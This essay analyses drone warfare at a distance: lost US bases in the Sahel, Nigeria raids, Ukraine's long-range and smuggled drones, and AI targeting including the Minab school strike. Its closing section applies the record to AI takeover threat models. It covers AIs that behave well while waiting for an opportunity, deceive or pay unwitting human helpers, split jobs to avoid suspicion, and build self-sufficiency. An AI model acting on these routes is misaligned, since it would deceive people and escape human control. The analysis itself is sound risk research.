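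The closure is much harder to blame for the region's violence, because French troops had already left Mali in 2022 and Niger in late 2023. The United Nations force had also left Mali, and a five-country alliance against the militants had collapsed. In Niger, perhaps 100 to 200 Russians replaced about 1,500 French and more than 1,000 American troops, according to Liam Karr, an analyst quoted by allAfrica.

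The timing also suggests that losing the base did not cause the rise in attacks. Pieter Van Ostaeyen, who tracks the region's militants, counted an average of 125 attacks a month by the main groups in the first five months of 2024, up from just over 50 in the same months of 2023. The Americans were still at Agadez throughout this increase. Their drones may have gathered a great deal of intelligence on the militants, but they evidently didn't stop the insurgency from growing.

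### Two hostages

In *Statement by General Dagvin R.M. Anderson* (Anderson, 2026), the head of Africa Command told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 May 2026 that coups and strained relations had "dramatically diminished" American access to bases and airspace in Africa over the previous five years. He wrote that a "Black Hole" had made it harder to monitor West Africa and respond to crises there. In spoken testimony, he attributed this "intelligence black hole" to a 75% cut in American forces over a decade and to similar cuts by allies, Air Force Times reported. When a senator asked whether the command could disrupt threats from the Sahel, Anderson said this was very difficult to judge with so few forces there.

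Anderson's main example was a pair of kidnappings. In 2020 American forces rescued Philip Walton, an American kidnapped in Niger, within 96 hours. They had surveillance aircraft and permission to fly. In October 2025 gunmen seized another American, the missionary pilot Kevin Rideout, from his home in Niamey, about 100 yards from the presidential palace. Seven months later Rideout was still missing, and Anderson said the United States now lacked the assured access and surveillance that had made Walton's rescue possible.

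Some independent evidence suggests that the Americans were having trouble finding Rideout. In March 2026 officials believed that JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the Sahel, was holding him in Mali, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Rideout later said that his captors belonged to JNIM's rival, the Islamic State's Sahel branch, according to *American missionary abducted in Niger freed after nearly 10 months of captivity* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026). The officials may have been wrong, or one group may have sold him to the other.

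On 27 February the United States lifted sanctions on Mali's defence minister and other senior officials, whom it had accused of ties to Russian mercenaries. It hoped that Mali would in return let American drones and other aircraft fly over the country again, partly to look for Rideout. The aircraft still had no agreed place to take off from. In April militants linked to al-Qaeda attacked across Mali, seized a major city and killed the defence minister.

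Rideout went free in August 2026, after nearly ten months in captivity. An American official said the release was not a military rescue and had happened "by other means", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *American missionary kidnapped in Niger soon to be reunited with family* (2026). Rideout thanked the Libyan National Army, which controls eastern Libya. Libyan officials gave Reuters three different explanations: a deal with the Islamic State, a ransom, and a Libyan raid in northern Mali. The American official thought a recent American operation in Nigeria had also put pressure on the kidnappers. That is possible, but the people who ordered the operation would benefit from that explanation.

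Rideout's case is less like Walton's than Anderson suggested. Walton's rescuers found him in northern Nigeria, where the government was friendly, while Rideout's captors took him to a part of Mali that the Islamic State mostly controlled. A rescue there would have been dangerous even with a Reaper overhead. The base at Agadez would still have helped, especially in the first days, when the kidnappers had to drive him out of Niger.

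### Back into Nigeria

As the United States lost access to the Sahel, it gained some access to Nigeria, to the south. In late 2025 American contractors began surveillance flights over Nigeria from Ghana. On 25 December a Navy ship fired missiles at what the United States said were Islamic State positions in Sokoto, in north-west Nigeria. Although the missiles came from the sea, the strikes still depended on a local runway for the aircraft that looked for targets beforehand. President Trump said the strikes were meant to stop the killing of Christians, but Nigeria's government and many experts on the conflict rejected that account of the violence.

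In February 2026 about 200 American troops arrived in Nigeria, and several Reapers began flying from the airfield at Bauchi, in the north-east. They were there to gather intelligence, not to carry out strikes, according to Associated Press' *US Sends Drones to Nigeria Alongside Troops for Intelligence and Training*. The two countries set up a joint intelligence cell that passed information to Nigerian commanders, according to TRT World's *US confirms troops on ground in Nigeria in renewed push against militants*.

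In mid-May, within two days of Anderson's testimony, American and Nigerian forces attacked a fortified camp at Metele, near Lake Chad. Their target was Abu Bilal al-Minuki, whom American officials described as the Islamic State's second in command worldwide. About two dozen commandos, including members of the Navy's SEAL Team 6, went in to capture him. Task & Purpose reported that after nearly three hours of fighting, they called in an air strike that killed him. No American or Nigerian soldiers were hurt. Africa Command later said the operation and further strikes over the following days had killed about 200 fighters.

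In early July Anderson said most of the forces sent for the operation had left, and called the operation a model for working with other African countries. At the end of August the Pentagon was preparing to withdraw nearly 200 more. Slayton (2026) wrote in *US to pull additional combat troops from Nigeria* that it wasn't clear why so many had still been there. Small teams of trainers and intelligence analysts were due to stay. Nigeria's military called the withdrawal a routine adjustment and said the two countries would keep sharing intelligence, according to Isamotu (2026), in *Why U.S. Withdrew 200 Troops From Nigeria*.

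Gunmen have continued to attack civilians and military sites in northern Nigeria. In *Nigeria offers clues to new US Africa strategy* (Jamiu, 2026), Beverly Ochieng, an analyst at the consultancy Control Risks, said that Washington tends to intervene where it can show "symbolic or quick wins", even if the insurgency stays as strong as before.

### Single strikes and long campaigns

The United States could still kill a particular man after losing its nearby bases, as it did in Kabul. Its main loss was the ability to watch many people at once and keep attacking them. A government can devote months of analysis and as many flights as it takes to one very important target, but not to every commander in an organisation, especially when each drone spends much of its time travelling.

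Occasional strikes can leave a militant group growing even if every missile hits its intended target. Suppose a group has 40 commanders and trains ten new ones a year. If its enemy kills one a year, the group has 49 after one year. If its enemy kills 20 a year, it has 30 after one year and none after four. Real groups are less predictable than this hypothetical one.

Somalia is a useful comparison because American troops left and then came back. In late 2020 Trump ended a deployment that had been helping Somali forces fight al-Shabaab. Troops then flew in and out for short visits, which military leaders called "commuting to work" and considered ineffective. The deployment resumed 18 months later. By July 2026 about 600 American military personnel were in the country, supporting a campaign of more than a hundred air strikes a year. Much of the increase in strikes is due to Trump's readiness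 to order them, but the most intense American air campaign in Africa is in a country with American troops and a local army to work with.

The Nigerian case suggests that lost access can sometimes be replaced, at least for a while. The Reapers had been at Bauchi for only about three months when al-Minuki died. The United States also had a local army to fight beside and a government that had invited it in, and it had neither in Afghanistan after 2021. Al-Minuki's death can't be credited to the drones alone, since the attackers had substantial help on the ground.

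Bauchi could not replace Agadez for flights over Mali, however. Rideout was reportedly in Ménaka, a region of eastern Mali roughly 1,000 km from Bauchi. A Reaper could easily fly there and stay for hours, but the direct route crosses Niger, whose rulers had just expelled the Americans, and Mali had not agreed to the flights either. Another base in Nigeria would not have given the Americans permission to use that airspace.

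### Do commanders overstate the loss?

Commanders who say they can't see enough are usually also asking for more aircraft. Anderson proposed new sensors and AI for the Sahel and ended the statement with a request for dedicated surveillance assets. When senators asked Kurilla in 2024 whether he had received all the surveillance assets he wanted, he said he doubted any commander ever had.

"Black hole" is an exaggeration. In 2025, after Agadez had closed, the United States gave Mali intelligence that helped lead to a strike on senior JNIM leaders. The 75% figure measures the fall in American forces over ten years, and nobody has published a figure for how much intelligence the United States lost as a result. An infantry company and a drone squadron of similar size may collect very different amounts of intelligence.

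Other evidence supports the commanders. An American official was already describing the damage in 2024, and according to a 2026 article in Just Security, Washington had largely lost its ability to monitor the region. The strongest evidence is probably the deal with Mali. Washington lifted sanctions on men accused of working with Russian mercenaries, which was embarrassing and came with no guarantee of anything in return. It would have had little reason to do this if it could already collect the intelligence it needed.

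The White House had the opposite incentive. Officials in 2021 needed the withdrawal to look safe, and a year later they presented Zawahiri's death as proof that it was. But that was one success against a man who hardly moved, and Kurilla and Anderson were responsible for watching thousands of mobile fighters. The commanders' account of day-to-day surveillance is probably more accurate, even allowing for their interest in funding.

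Anderson's testimony conflates a shortage of bases and permission to fly with a shortage of aircraft, though the two need different remedies. After the losses in the war with Iran and the reported transfers to Latin America, few Reapers might be available for a new runway in Ghana or Côte d'Ivoire.

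## Substitutes for the nearby base, the link and the informant

Armed forces that lose a runway or run short of Reapers can still hit a distant target by firing from a ship, sending one-way drones, or smuggling drones close to the target beforehand. Software can steer an aircraft whose radio link has failed, and satellites and sensors can provide some of the information an informant would. Each substitute removes only some of the dependence on nearby bases, radio links and informants.

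| Substitute | What it replaces | What it still needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missiles from ships | The airfield and its host | Correct coordinates, and often permission to cross a third country | Little time to wait for a target |
| Drones flown from ships | The airfield and its host | A link, intelligence, and often permission to cross a third country | A suitable ship kept nearby |
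| One-way attack drones | An airfield close to the target | A target that stays put | Every aircraft launched |
| Smuggled drones | The airfield and most of the flight | Agents inside the country | Long secret preparation |
| On-board guidance | The link, for part of the flight | A stored map and a description of the target | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Satellites, sensors and AI | Some informants | Up-to-date records and people to check them | Mistakes made faster |

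### Missiles and drones from the sea

A warship in international waters needs no host government. In August 1998, two weeks after the embassy bombings in East Africa, American ships fired dozens of cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan, but bin Laden was not there. The missiles had to cross Pakistan, and an American general was in the country that evening to assure its army that the missiles weren't Indian.

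Newer Tomahawks can change target in flight and circle for a while, but they can't watch a house for days. They work best against buildings, which makes the age of the coordinates very important. They cost roughly $2 million each, and a ship that has fired all its missiles normally has to return to port to reload.

Drones flown from a ship would keep their main advantage, the ability to wait. Schroden (2022), in *New Ideas for Over-the-Horizon Counterterrorism in Afghanistan*, suggested a sea base off the coast of Pakistan. That coast is about 1,100 km from Kabul, roughly half as far as the Gulf is, so each orbit would need about half as many aircraft. Schroden thought an aircraft carrier was too valuable for this and knew of no other American ship that was ready, so the military would have to rent, convert or build one. A cheaper version would be a "lilypad", a ship where drones only refuel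 and get light maintenance.

Flying drones from ships now looks feasible. General Atomics flew a short-take-off relative of the Reaper from a British carrier in November 2023, and a year later a Turkish armed drone, the TB3, took off from and landed on a smaller ship. But keeping a drone constantly overhead would take far more than these few trial flights did. Drones from a ship off Pakistan would also need Pakistan's permission to fly north across the country.

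### One-way drones over Russia

A drone that never returns can reach twice as far as one that has to fly home. The example drone from the discussion of airfields, which had to turn back at 3,000 km, could hit a target 6,000 km away.

A one-way drone can also be cheap, since it needs no landing gear and its engine has to last only one flight. Ukraine's FP-1 reportedly cost about $55,000 in 2025. The price of one Reaper under the Air Force's last contract would buy almost 300 of them.

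Ukraine has used such drones to attack increasingly distant Russian oil and gas plants. In June 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the drones had hit Tyumen, in Siberia, and could now fly 3,000 km, according to Reuters' *Zelensky says Ukraine drones hit Russia’s Tyumen, now have 3,000km range* (2026). In July the Ukrainian military said it had struck a refinery in Omsk, nearly 2,500 km from the border.

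The longest strike so far seems to be the 9 September FP-1 attack on a gas condensate plant at Novy Urengoy in north-western Siberia. The Kyiv Independent's *New record set* (2026) reports the Ukrainian military's figure of 3,200 km from the border, but Meduza's *Ukrainian drones strike Russia’s key gas-producing region for the first time* (2026) puts the distance at about 2,800 km. The straight-line distance on a map supports Meduza's figure. The military may have measured from the launch site or along the flight path.

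Both sides agree that there was a fire at Novy Urengoy. The regional governor blamed falling debris, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2026) said in *More than 3,000 km away* that they were still assessing the damage.

The evidence for the campaign as a whole is better because it doesn't depend on either military. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks have cut the amount of oil Russia refines* (2026) cites two oil industry sources who told Reuters that Russian refineries were processing about 400,000 tonnes a day by mid-November 2026, down from more than 700,000 in late October. The attacks had disrupted or stopped 15 of the 35 largest refineries, up from nine a week earlier. A week later, Bloomberg reported that refining was at its lowest in more than 20 years, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian oil refining drops to 20-year low* (2026).

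Ukraine loses very large numbers of drones to get these results. Russia's Defence Ministry said it shot down 354 in one night in June 2026, according to WNYC's *Ukrainian drones strike a St. Petersburg oil terminal ahead of Putin visit*. Even if the true number was half that, Ukraine lost about as many aircraft that night as the United States had Reapers before the war with Iran.

Cheap drones make such losses bearable. Suppose each drone has only a 5% chance of getting through. If Ukraine sends 45, the chance that at least one arrives is

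$$1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 0.90$$

At $55,000 each, the 45 drones cost about $2.5 million, not much more than one Tomahawk. But one hit seldom disables a refinery permanently, and in November Ukraine was attacking refineries almost daily, with increasing numbers of drones.

None of this required following a person. Refineries are huge, appear on public maps and don't move. At an assumed 200 km/h, the flight to Novy Urengoy takes 14 hours. A one-way drone launched from that distance when Ayman al-Zawahiri stepped onto his Kabul balcony in the morning would have arrived in the evening. Ukraine also has a faster weapon, the Flamingo cruise missile. According to DW, the Ukrainian military said it had used Flamingos to hit a factory about 1,400 km away that reportedly makes ballistic missiles.

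The political effect of the damage is less clear. Ukrainian officials say the attacks are meant to push President Vladimir Putin towards a peace deal. In August 2026, *Ukraine’s drones hit a major Russian refinery 800 miles from the border* (Novikov, 2026) reported no sign that this was working. The steepest fall in refining came later, so that judgement may be out of date.

### Drones smuggled in by truck

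Ukraine had hit targets even farther away a year earlier with very short-range drones. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, launched them from trucks near Russian air bases. One of the bases, Belaya, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

The operation, called Spiderweb, took 18 months to plan, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Ukrainian agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and had wooden containers assembled there, with roofs that opened by remote control. Ukrainian officials say trucks carried 117 drones near the targets. The attack on a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

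Footage of the controls shows software that can send data over ordinary 3G and 4G phone networks, so the pilots may have been in Ukraine. If so, Russia's mobile network took the place of a satellite and a relay station like Ramstein.

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft. Much lower counts came from analysts who compared satellite images with the SBU's videos, including those at Janes, TWZ (*Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*, 2025) and The Insider (*Operation Spiderweb*). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025) reports a NATO official's estimate, and *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) cites an American one.

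| Who counted | Destroyed | Damaged or hit |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | No figure | 41 hit in all |
| Ukrainian security council official | At least 13 | No figure |
| Senior NATO official | At least 10 to 13 | 40 in all, including those destroyed |
| American officials | Around 10 | No figure |
| Janes | 12 | 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| TWZ | 10 or 11 bombers | No total |
| The Insider | 15 on satellite images, up to 23 on drone video | No figure |

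The best-supported total is about a dozen aircraft destroyed. The SBU may have counted every aircraft that a drone touched, and TWZ notes that some drones may have landed on their targets without exploding. Two radar planes in the SBU's video may already have been out of service, since at least one was missing engines.

Losing a dozen aircraft was still serious. Seven were Tu-95MS bombers, which have been out of production for decades, and Liang cites a rough estimate that Russia had about 52 of them.

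Israel did something similar less than two weeks later, when it opened its June 2025 war with Iran. Israeli officials told reporters that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled explosive drones and other guided weapons into Iran long before. Agents launched drones from a hidden site near Tehran at missile launchers and fired other weapons at air defences, which helped Israeli aircraft get through. Journalists with sources in Israeli intelligence later described dozens of recruits working inside Iran, many of them Iranians.

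The Israeli account is harder to check than the Ukrainian one. The Mossad released video of some of the attacks, but Israeli jets were bombing the same kinds of targets that night, and there seems to be no independent count of what the smuggled weapons destroyed.

Both operations still needed people near the target. They replaced mechanics at a friendly airfield with agents on enemy soil, who face prison or execution if caught. The method is also slow to repeat. Ukraine spent 18 months preparing for a one-day attack, and after such an attack the enemy can search trucks and move its aircraft. One-way drones launched from Ukraine's own territory have to get past hundreds of kilometres of air defences, but Ukraine can send more the next night.

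### Flying on without a signal

The SBU said that some of Spiderweb's drones lost their signal, switched to artificial intelligence along a preplanned route, and set off their warheads when they reached their targets. A drone that does this has to determine its position and then recognise its target without help from a pilot.

Most drones find their position from navigation satellites, whose signals are faint and easy to jam. Without those signals, a drone can estimate its position by using motion sensors to track every turn and change of speed from its starting point. Errors add up along the way, so if the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it is off by 10 km after 1,000 km. The drone can correct the estimate by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored pictures. Cruise missiles have long used a form of this method, but small computers and cameras are now cheap enough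 to put in a single-use drone.

Near the target, another program looks for a particular shape, such as a bomber seen from above, and steers towards it. In the easier version, the pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if jamming cuts the connection during the last few hundred metres. This kind of guidance has spread quickly. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract.

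It is hard to judge how well any of this works in combat. TWZ could not confirm the SBU's account, and the SBU did not say how many drones had switched to AI or how many of those hit a target. Janes thinks the software could fly drones to set points, but that pilots probably took over for the final approach. Autonomy was therefore probably a backup for the link in Spiderweb.

Cheap methods can also fool weapons that identify targets by matching images. Russian crews have scattered tyres over the wings of parked bombers for this purpose.

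Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by connecting a small drone to its pilot with a thin glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. Radio jamming has no effect on the fibre, and the pilot sees a clear picture until the end of the flight. But the fibre reaches only tens of kilometres, so the pilot has to be near the front, which satellite control had made unnecessary.

On-board guidance suits targets that look alike and are military wherever they are, such as tanks and bombers. A program can learn to recognize a Tu-95, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing one man in Kabul from another. Once a drone has lost its signal, nobody can order it to turn away if a child walks into the yard.

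### Watching without informants

Satellites can observe a country without anyone's permission, because no state owns the space above its airspace. But a satellite 500 km up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and has a useful view of any one place for only a few minutes at a time. Launching more satellites can shorten the gaps, but a series of pictures is still much better for detecting new construction than for following a person on the ground.

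Africa Command wants to monitor the Sahel by combining several incomplete sources of information. In May 2026 Anderson proposed linking a few surveillance aircraft, ground sensors and satellites through a commercial satellite connection, and using AI to sort the data and send it to the people who need it. The command has tested cheap ground sensors and commercial surveillance equipment with AI at Flintlock, its yearly exercise with African special forces.

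The sensors could report on traffic along a desert track for weeks, which no available Reaper could do. Someone still has to put them there and replace them when they break or a herder finds them. Nigeria's soldiers could do this near Lake Chad. In Mali and Niger, it would require cooperation from governments that have been pushing the Americans out, or local people willing to take the risk. The proposal would make better use of a few aircraft, but it doesn't solve the problem of access.

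Schroden suggested collecting intelligence in Afghanistan through phones and the internet. According to the World Bank, about 58% of Afghans used mobile phones, and many were probably on social media. American hackers could break into phone and Wi-Fi networks, and into the devices of Taliban agencies that were probably gathering their own information on ISIS-K. Contractors could study public Facebook posts more cheaply.

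The most unusual of these ideas was an app that pays people small sums to photograph things near where they live. The company behind it first asked users for facts it could check, then gave reliable users more valuable tasks and more money. The app replaces the intelligence officer, but its users are still informants, and the Taliban might treat them as such. An enemy could also pass the reliability test by sending accurate reports, as Humam al-Balawi, a doctor, did before he blew himself up at the CIA's base near Khost.

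AI can search such data for people as well as places. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that an Israeli AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the system was right about 90% of the time in a sample check, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

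If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The check also relied on other intelligence about who was a militant. Gaza is a poor model for remote war because Israel is next door and had monitored the territory's phones for years. American analysts had far less phone data from Somalia and Yemen.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The United States used AI to choose targets on a large scale in its war with Iran. Its main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and strike planning in one program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first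 day and that American forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days.

These figures show that the system was fast, but there seem to be no public figures for how often its suggestions in Iran were right. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time in army tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. The technology has changed a lot since then, and recognising a tank in a picture is a different task from knowing what a building is used for.

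On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), 25 senators cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

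The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the target database still listed it as military. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it seemed to have become a school but, according to press accounts of the investigation, recorded this in a program that was not connected to the database. Staff looked at the site several more times over the years, but nobody corrected the entry.

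The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Outdated data was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

The missing note was only one of the failures. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the system warned that intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, which makes haste a weak excuse. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* says the normal procedure was to check old data against newer satellite imagery. Such images showed new walls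 and a separate entrance.

An invented example shows why old data is so dangerous when a system works quickly. Suppose a site has a 3% chance each year of changing its use. After seven years, the share of sites that have changed is

$$1 - 0.97^7 \approx 19\%$$

A list of 1,000 targets would then contain about 190 wrong entries. If one in 20 of those sites had become a school, clinic or home, about ten strikes would hit such buildings, however accurate the missiles were. Twenty people working around the clock to check 1,000 targets in a day would have less than half an hour for each.

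### Was AI to blame for Minab?

Semafor's anonymous sources blamed human reviewers instead of AI. They may have wanted to protect the program, but the rest of the evidence mostly supports them, since the wrong label was years old and people chose to ignore the warnings. AI may still have contributed by producing targets faster than anyone could check them properly, but investigators have not shown that it did.

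Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) argues that the strike violated the laws of war and was not "a blameless mistake". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the programme that became Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work.

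The military has been slow to explain what happened. Investigators submitted a report in April, but Central Command was still holding it in July. By early July nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review of the strike. One American official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, but other sources told Cohen both could have gone ahead at the same time.

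A drone camera over the school might have prevented the strike. The missile hit on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, so a Reaper circling for an hour that morning would probably have filmed children arriving. The people watching could still have missed them, as the team in Kabul missed a child who was on its own video. Keeping a drone over each of 1,000 targets would also have been impossible.

Software could have done some of the same work. Some targeting experts want a program that compares every entry in the database with public sources such as Google Maps and sends any discrepancies to a person. It might well have flagged the site in Minab, because public information showed a school there. But commanders had already bypassed other warnings and could have bypassed this one too.

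## What the drone record implies for an AI using force at a distance

An AI runs on computers in a limited number of buildings, far from most of the people it could threaten. Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, could coerce or defeat people anywhere in the world. Others worry more about a small group in command of an AI. Drone campaigns offer some evidence on both fears, because their decision-makers were also thousands of miles from their targets but still needed bases and ground intelligence close to those targets.

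| What a drone campaign needs | Possible counterpart for an AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Link and relay station | Computer networks | A copy of the AI can run at the far end |
| Forward airfield | Data centres, power, factories and robots | Other people build and maintain them for their own reasons |
| Host-nation consent | Help from people the AI persuades, pays or deceives | Helpers may not know what they are helping with |
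| Permissive airspace | Operators who can't or won't switch the AI off | The AI's home is within their reach |
| Informants | Knowledge of local physical facts | Phones, cameras and databases already hold some of it |

An AI could take over much of the work of a drone campaign, but not all of it. The Guardian's breakdown of one drone orbit lists 212 people, of whom 77 are maintainers. The other 135 fly the aircraft, watch video, analyse intelligence or manage, mostly in front of screens. An AI that could do all 135 jobs would still need the maintainers, 55 of whom work at the forward base.

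Replacing the other 135 with an AI could matter a great deal to a small group, because it would have far fewer people to persuade. Staff can refuse orders, or talk to journalists as the former sensor operator Brandon Bryant did. Lawyers can also object, and one lawyer's objection is why the first armed Predators' crews worked in Virginia instead of Germany.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

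In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs of roughly human ability are a reason for worry. He assumed that many of them turned on people together and asked who would win, leaving aside whether they ever would turn on people. Karnofsky has since joined the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

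His answer depends on numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take $10^{30}$ operations and that one copy would need $10^{14}$ operations a second to run. The computation used for training could then run a single copy for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

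or 300 million copies for one year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. Both inputs are rough, and an error of a factor of ten in either would change the result by the same factor.

Each copy could do whatever a person can do from a computer at home. Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilization using only the internet. Drone pilots and analysts already work in much this way, and their experience suggests that adding remote workers doesn't solve every problem. In the campaign the Pentagon team studied in 2012, another million analysts would have had the same 50 monthly reports of phone data from Yemen.

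However, Karnofsky expects the AIs to acquire bodies. They could earn money, rent property through human allies, operate robots from a distance and eventually build their own military equipment. He thinks people would unintentionally do most of this work for them, since putting AIs in charge of company decisions, vehicles and perhaps weapons would be profitable. In the meantime, the AIs would mostly behave well and wait for a good opportunity, as people often do before a revolution.

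### Conquerors and their local allies

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has used history to argue that a small force can take over a large region without an overwhelming technological advantage. His examples, all from the early sixteenth century, are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

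Local allies supplied most of the strength for the conquest of Mexico. In 1521 Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo suggests that a war over AI might likewise be between groups of people, one of them with AI advisers. By the time that side won, the advisers might be its real rulers.

Critics attribute much of the conquerors' success to smallpox and other European diseases. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also estimates that disease cut the strength of the American empires by no more than about 90%, which still left them far larger than the Spanish forces. But a state that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, which could leave it with much less than 10% of its strength. Other critics think horses, steel and ships gave the Europeans a larger advantage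 than Kokotajlo allows.

The examples of conquest are fairly good evidence that outsiders can win with few people of their own. They are weaker evidence that outsiders can win from a distance, because the conquerors were there in person. Cortés could see which cities resented the Aztecs, and Pizarro could take the Inca emperor hostage. In that respect they were more like special forces on the ground than a drone crew in Nevada.

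Allies can also use a distant partner for their own purposes. Pakistani agencies pointed the CIA to militants who had attacked Pakistan. Yemeni officials may have tricked the United States into killing a political rival. Humam al-Balawi sent the CIA accurate reports until he was close enough to kill its officers. An AI might be better at cross-checking what people told it, but Balawi's information had passed some checks because it was true. An AI that could do no more than communicate with its allies would find it hard to tell which were loyal and which were waiting to betray it.

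### Paying strangers

An AI would need much less trust to hire someone for an errand than to form an alliance. RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Freelance sites already let customers hire strangers they never meet. The worker doesn't need to know who the customer is or what the job is for.

An AI could get people to run errands by paying them. Someone who delivers a parcel for a fair price is acting in their own interest, as far as they know. This option would remain even if AI is not much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology*.

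A stranger with a phone can carry something or describe a building, but can't change a Reaper's engine without training. Every worker could also become a witness. Splitting a job into innocent-looking parts would make each worker less likely to suspect anything, but it would take more workers, which makes it more likely that one won't turn up.

Coaching could widen the range of tasks that untrained people can do. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo about a future robot economy, says a possible step towards it is superintelligent AIs talking unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. The CIA could not coach informants this way in Waziristan, where they risked death for carrying its equipment. An AI that hired people openly in a peaceful country could do so far more easily, at least until the police began to investigate.

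### How soon could AI maintain its own hardware?

If people refused to help, an AI would eventually need to run its own power stations, mines and chip factories. Cotra, who now works at the AI testing organisation METR, calls an AI that can do this self-sufficient. Such an AI could still repair its machines and build more of them if everyone died of a plague. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree strongly about when AI might become self-sufficient.

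| | Ajeya Cotra | Timothy B. Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Very unlikely |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median estimate | Less than 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, has seen physical products spread slowly even after they worked. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots delivered lunch along the pavements, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He thinks reliability, repairs and thin profit margins probably held them back.

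They also disagree about humanoid robots. Cotra thinks existing robots are not very useful mainly because their software isn't good enough, so better AI could quickly make them much more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. Robots can dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, and they wear out much sooner than a human hand.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of robots an AI would need. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, the total after $n$ years is

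$$N = 10{,}000 \times (2^n - 1)$$

This gives more than a million robots after seven years, ten million after ten and 100 million after a little over 13. If each robot lasted only a week, keeping ten million at work would take 520 million new ones a year, and production would not reach that rate until the seventeenth year. Lee would probably object to the doubling itself. Most factories can already buy a simpler machine that does 90% of a task and leave the rest to a person, so they have little reason to order humanoids that break down.

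Knowledge may be harder to replace than labour. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on those tasks by then, since doing so would be profitable, or that the AIs will be able to learn by trial and error.

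The Reaper's record partly supports Lee's side. The Reaper is fairly simple compared with a chip factory, and the Air Force has flown it for many years, but maintaining it still takes mechanics, inspections and parts from several states. When Iran destroyed dozens of Reapers, the United States couldn't replace them quickly because the production line had closed. An AI that lost a lot of hardware in a war would need working chip factories as well as enough chips to get started. But the drone record can't settle the argument, because the Air Force had no general-purpose robots to test in the mechanics' jobs.

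Before AIs are fully self-sufficient, a few people might be enough to keep a large population of them running. Cotra suggested that thousands of people with cameras and earpieces could fill the gaps left by millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because the odd jobs are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee still expects AI to be able to run a society of willing human workers a decade or more before robots can replace them, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

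### One catastrophe or lasting control

After the United States lost its bases in Afghanistan, it could still carry out single drone strikes but not a steady campaign. The distinction matters for AI too, because an AI might need much less to kill a great many people than to run the world afterwards.

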